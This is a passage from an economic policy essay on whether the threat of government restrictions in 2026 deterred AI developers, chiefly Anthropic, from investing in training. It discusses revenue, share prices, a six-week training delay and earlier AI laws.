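The withdrawal was also too short to explain the change directly. To grow by 145% again, Anthropic would have needed $28.3 billion of revenue in the third quarter, $11.4 billion more than it made. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and at the average second-quarter rate the whole company made only about $2.4 billion in that time. Most of its products also stayed on sale throughout. Some customers may have left in June and never returned, but there were several other reasons to leave.

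Price cuts may have contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to El Comercio. A 20% price cut reduces revenue from a model by 20% unless customers use it more. Model quality may also have contributed. thezvi writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Astra was impressive, and that Fable had problems over data retention. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, because OpenAI launched it with less than a month of the quarter left.

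Mint reports that the warning of "material revenue losses" in Anthropic's prospectus concerns events in February. That month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Department of Defense named it a supply-chain risk. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the larger danger is that other customers will follow the government's example. The company also warned that actions similar to the June restrictions could damage its reputation with customers, employees and investors, whatever the final outcome.

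According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the prospectus also warns that stricter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. A company worried about this might respond to the threat of regulation by training sooner.

### How did investors react?

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. They use how its shares normally move with the market to predict their return on the day of the news, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the effect. This works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens that day, but none of the three main dates in 2026 meets those conditions.

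Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded on 12 June. Google and Amazon owned stakes in Anthropic, but these were small compared with the rest of their businesses, so even a large loss at Anthropic might hardly have moved their share prices. The directive also arrived on a Friday after American markets had closed, so investors had a weekend of other news before they could trade. Markets in which people bet on a private company's value would be more useful for estimating the directive's effect. thezvi used them to estimate that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue.

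On 26 June, OpenAI began its government-approved preview of GPT-5.6, and the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. Investors therefore got bad news about one developer and good news about another. If AI shares had barely moved that day, the two effects might have cancelled out.

On 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 after Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists other possible causes, including reports of an Anthropic discovery about encryption, rumours of strong November revenue, and the addition of the shares to indexes run by the financial company MSCI, which obliges some funds to buy them. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day and Alphabet rose 7.4%, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

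Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the market would account for only about three percentage points of the rise. But the shares had traded for only six days, too short a time to know how they normally moved. They had gained about 11% on the previous trading day, as MSCI's addition of Anthropic approached, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

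The delay was not entirely new information either, because Anthropic's filing of 26 October had disclosed that it was postponing the run for more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The price rise is therefore poor evidence that investors liked the delay, but it suggests they did not consider it a serious setback.

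The share offering is better evidence about whether money was available. The prospectus described the June restrictions, and buyers still paid $83 a share, above the initial range of $70 to $78. By 3 December the price was $114.59, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic va fi inclus pe 21 decembrie în indicele Nasdaq 100*. In mid-August, two months after the directive, some shareholders had predicted an even higher value of $2 trillion. El Comercio attributes the later fall in expectations to slower growth.

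The risk of restriction may still have lowered the price investors paid. But a somewhat lower share price would have had little effect on training, because Anthropic had enough left from the money it raised earlier to pay for several more models without the offering.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic, by contrast, chose to delay its next training run to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. Nothing in his explanation suggests that Anthropic expected to be unable to sell the model.

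Tech Trenches points out that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any proof of the delay. But a false statement in a prospectus can get a company into legal trouble, as the article concedes, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related work, according to Entrepreneur. That shifts effort away from making models more capable but doesn't necessarily reduce the company's total spending.

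The delay may have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group simulates how computing capacity, human researchers and AI systems together speed up AI research, and compares when dangerous capabilities arrive with and without the delay under many different assumptions.

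The effect is so small mainly because staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and experimenting on existing models. The postponed run then starts from a better position and makes up most of the lost time. The same model predicts that a 14-day wait before using each new AI model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Unlike the one-time training delay, that wait would slow every generation of models.

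These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, which nobody has yet been able to test for systems that do all of the research themselves. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is still compatible with Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay, because a company delayed by six weeks can lose much of its lead over its rivals even if the date of the first dangerous model hardly changes.

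### Did earlier rules drive developers away?

Opponents of earlier AI laws often predicted that developers would leave. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it also applied to companies based elsewhere, so companies could not avoid it by moving. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

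The governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody could test Kwon's prediction. California passed the weaker SB 53 a year later, and frontier developers stayed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gives a San Francisco address, and OpenAI is based there too. This shows that developers will tolerate a law that mostly requires disclosure, but SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties.

The EU's AI Act provides a somewhat better test, because it became law. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens and Renault warned that a draft could drive innovative companies abroad and lead investors to withdraw their money. The French developer Mistral nevertheless raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a year after the Act came into force. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act, while Meta refused.

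The warnings had some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could process images as well as text from the EU, complaining of unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute was over the use of personal data for training. It kept developing the models and released them elsewhere. So far, European rules have therefore affected where developers release some models more clearly than whether they train them. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so it's too early to know how they will respond to serious enforcement.

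### How could anyone measure the deterrent?

The simplest useful test would compare two similar developers, only one of which had become more worried about restriction. Suppose both spend $4 billion a year on training, then the worried developer raises its budget to $5 billion and the other raises its budget to $6 billion. If their budgets would otherwise have grown equally, the worry has reduced investment by $1 billion a year, even though both developers spent more.

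The events of June 2026 do not allow a comparison between restricted and unrestricted developers, because OpenAI faced a restriction within two weeks of Anthropic, too soon for their training budgets to diverge. A rival that escapes restriction may also invest more in the hope of winning the restricted company's customers, in which case comparing the two would overstate the deterrent. Chinese developers are a poor comparison group because they have less access to advanced chips.

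Researchers could instead compare projects within one company. If the company expected restrictions only on models with strong hacking abilities, researchers could check whether it cut spending on those models relative to others. They could also look for an unusual number of models just below a law's computing threshold. That would suggest that developers were avoiding the rule, though not that they were investing less overall.

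Anthropic's listing will make event studies easier once its shares have traded for longer. A surprising court ruling or a close vote in Congress would be a good event to study. But share prices reflect expected profits, not investment, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example of two developers, restricting both stopped them from training new models but raised their profits. Anthropic's shares could therefore rise on news of a rule that made it train less.

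The most direct evidence would be developers' own forecasts. Before each training run, a company could record how likely it thought a restriction was, how long it expected the restriction to last, and how much it planned to spend. An outside evaluator could later check whether budgets fell when companies expected likelier or longer restrictions. The evaluator would need internal records from the time, because a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to exaggerate how much the rules deter investment.
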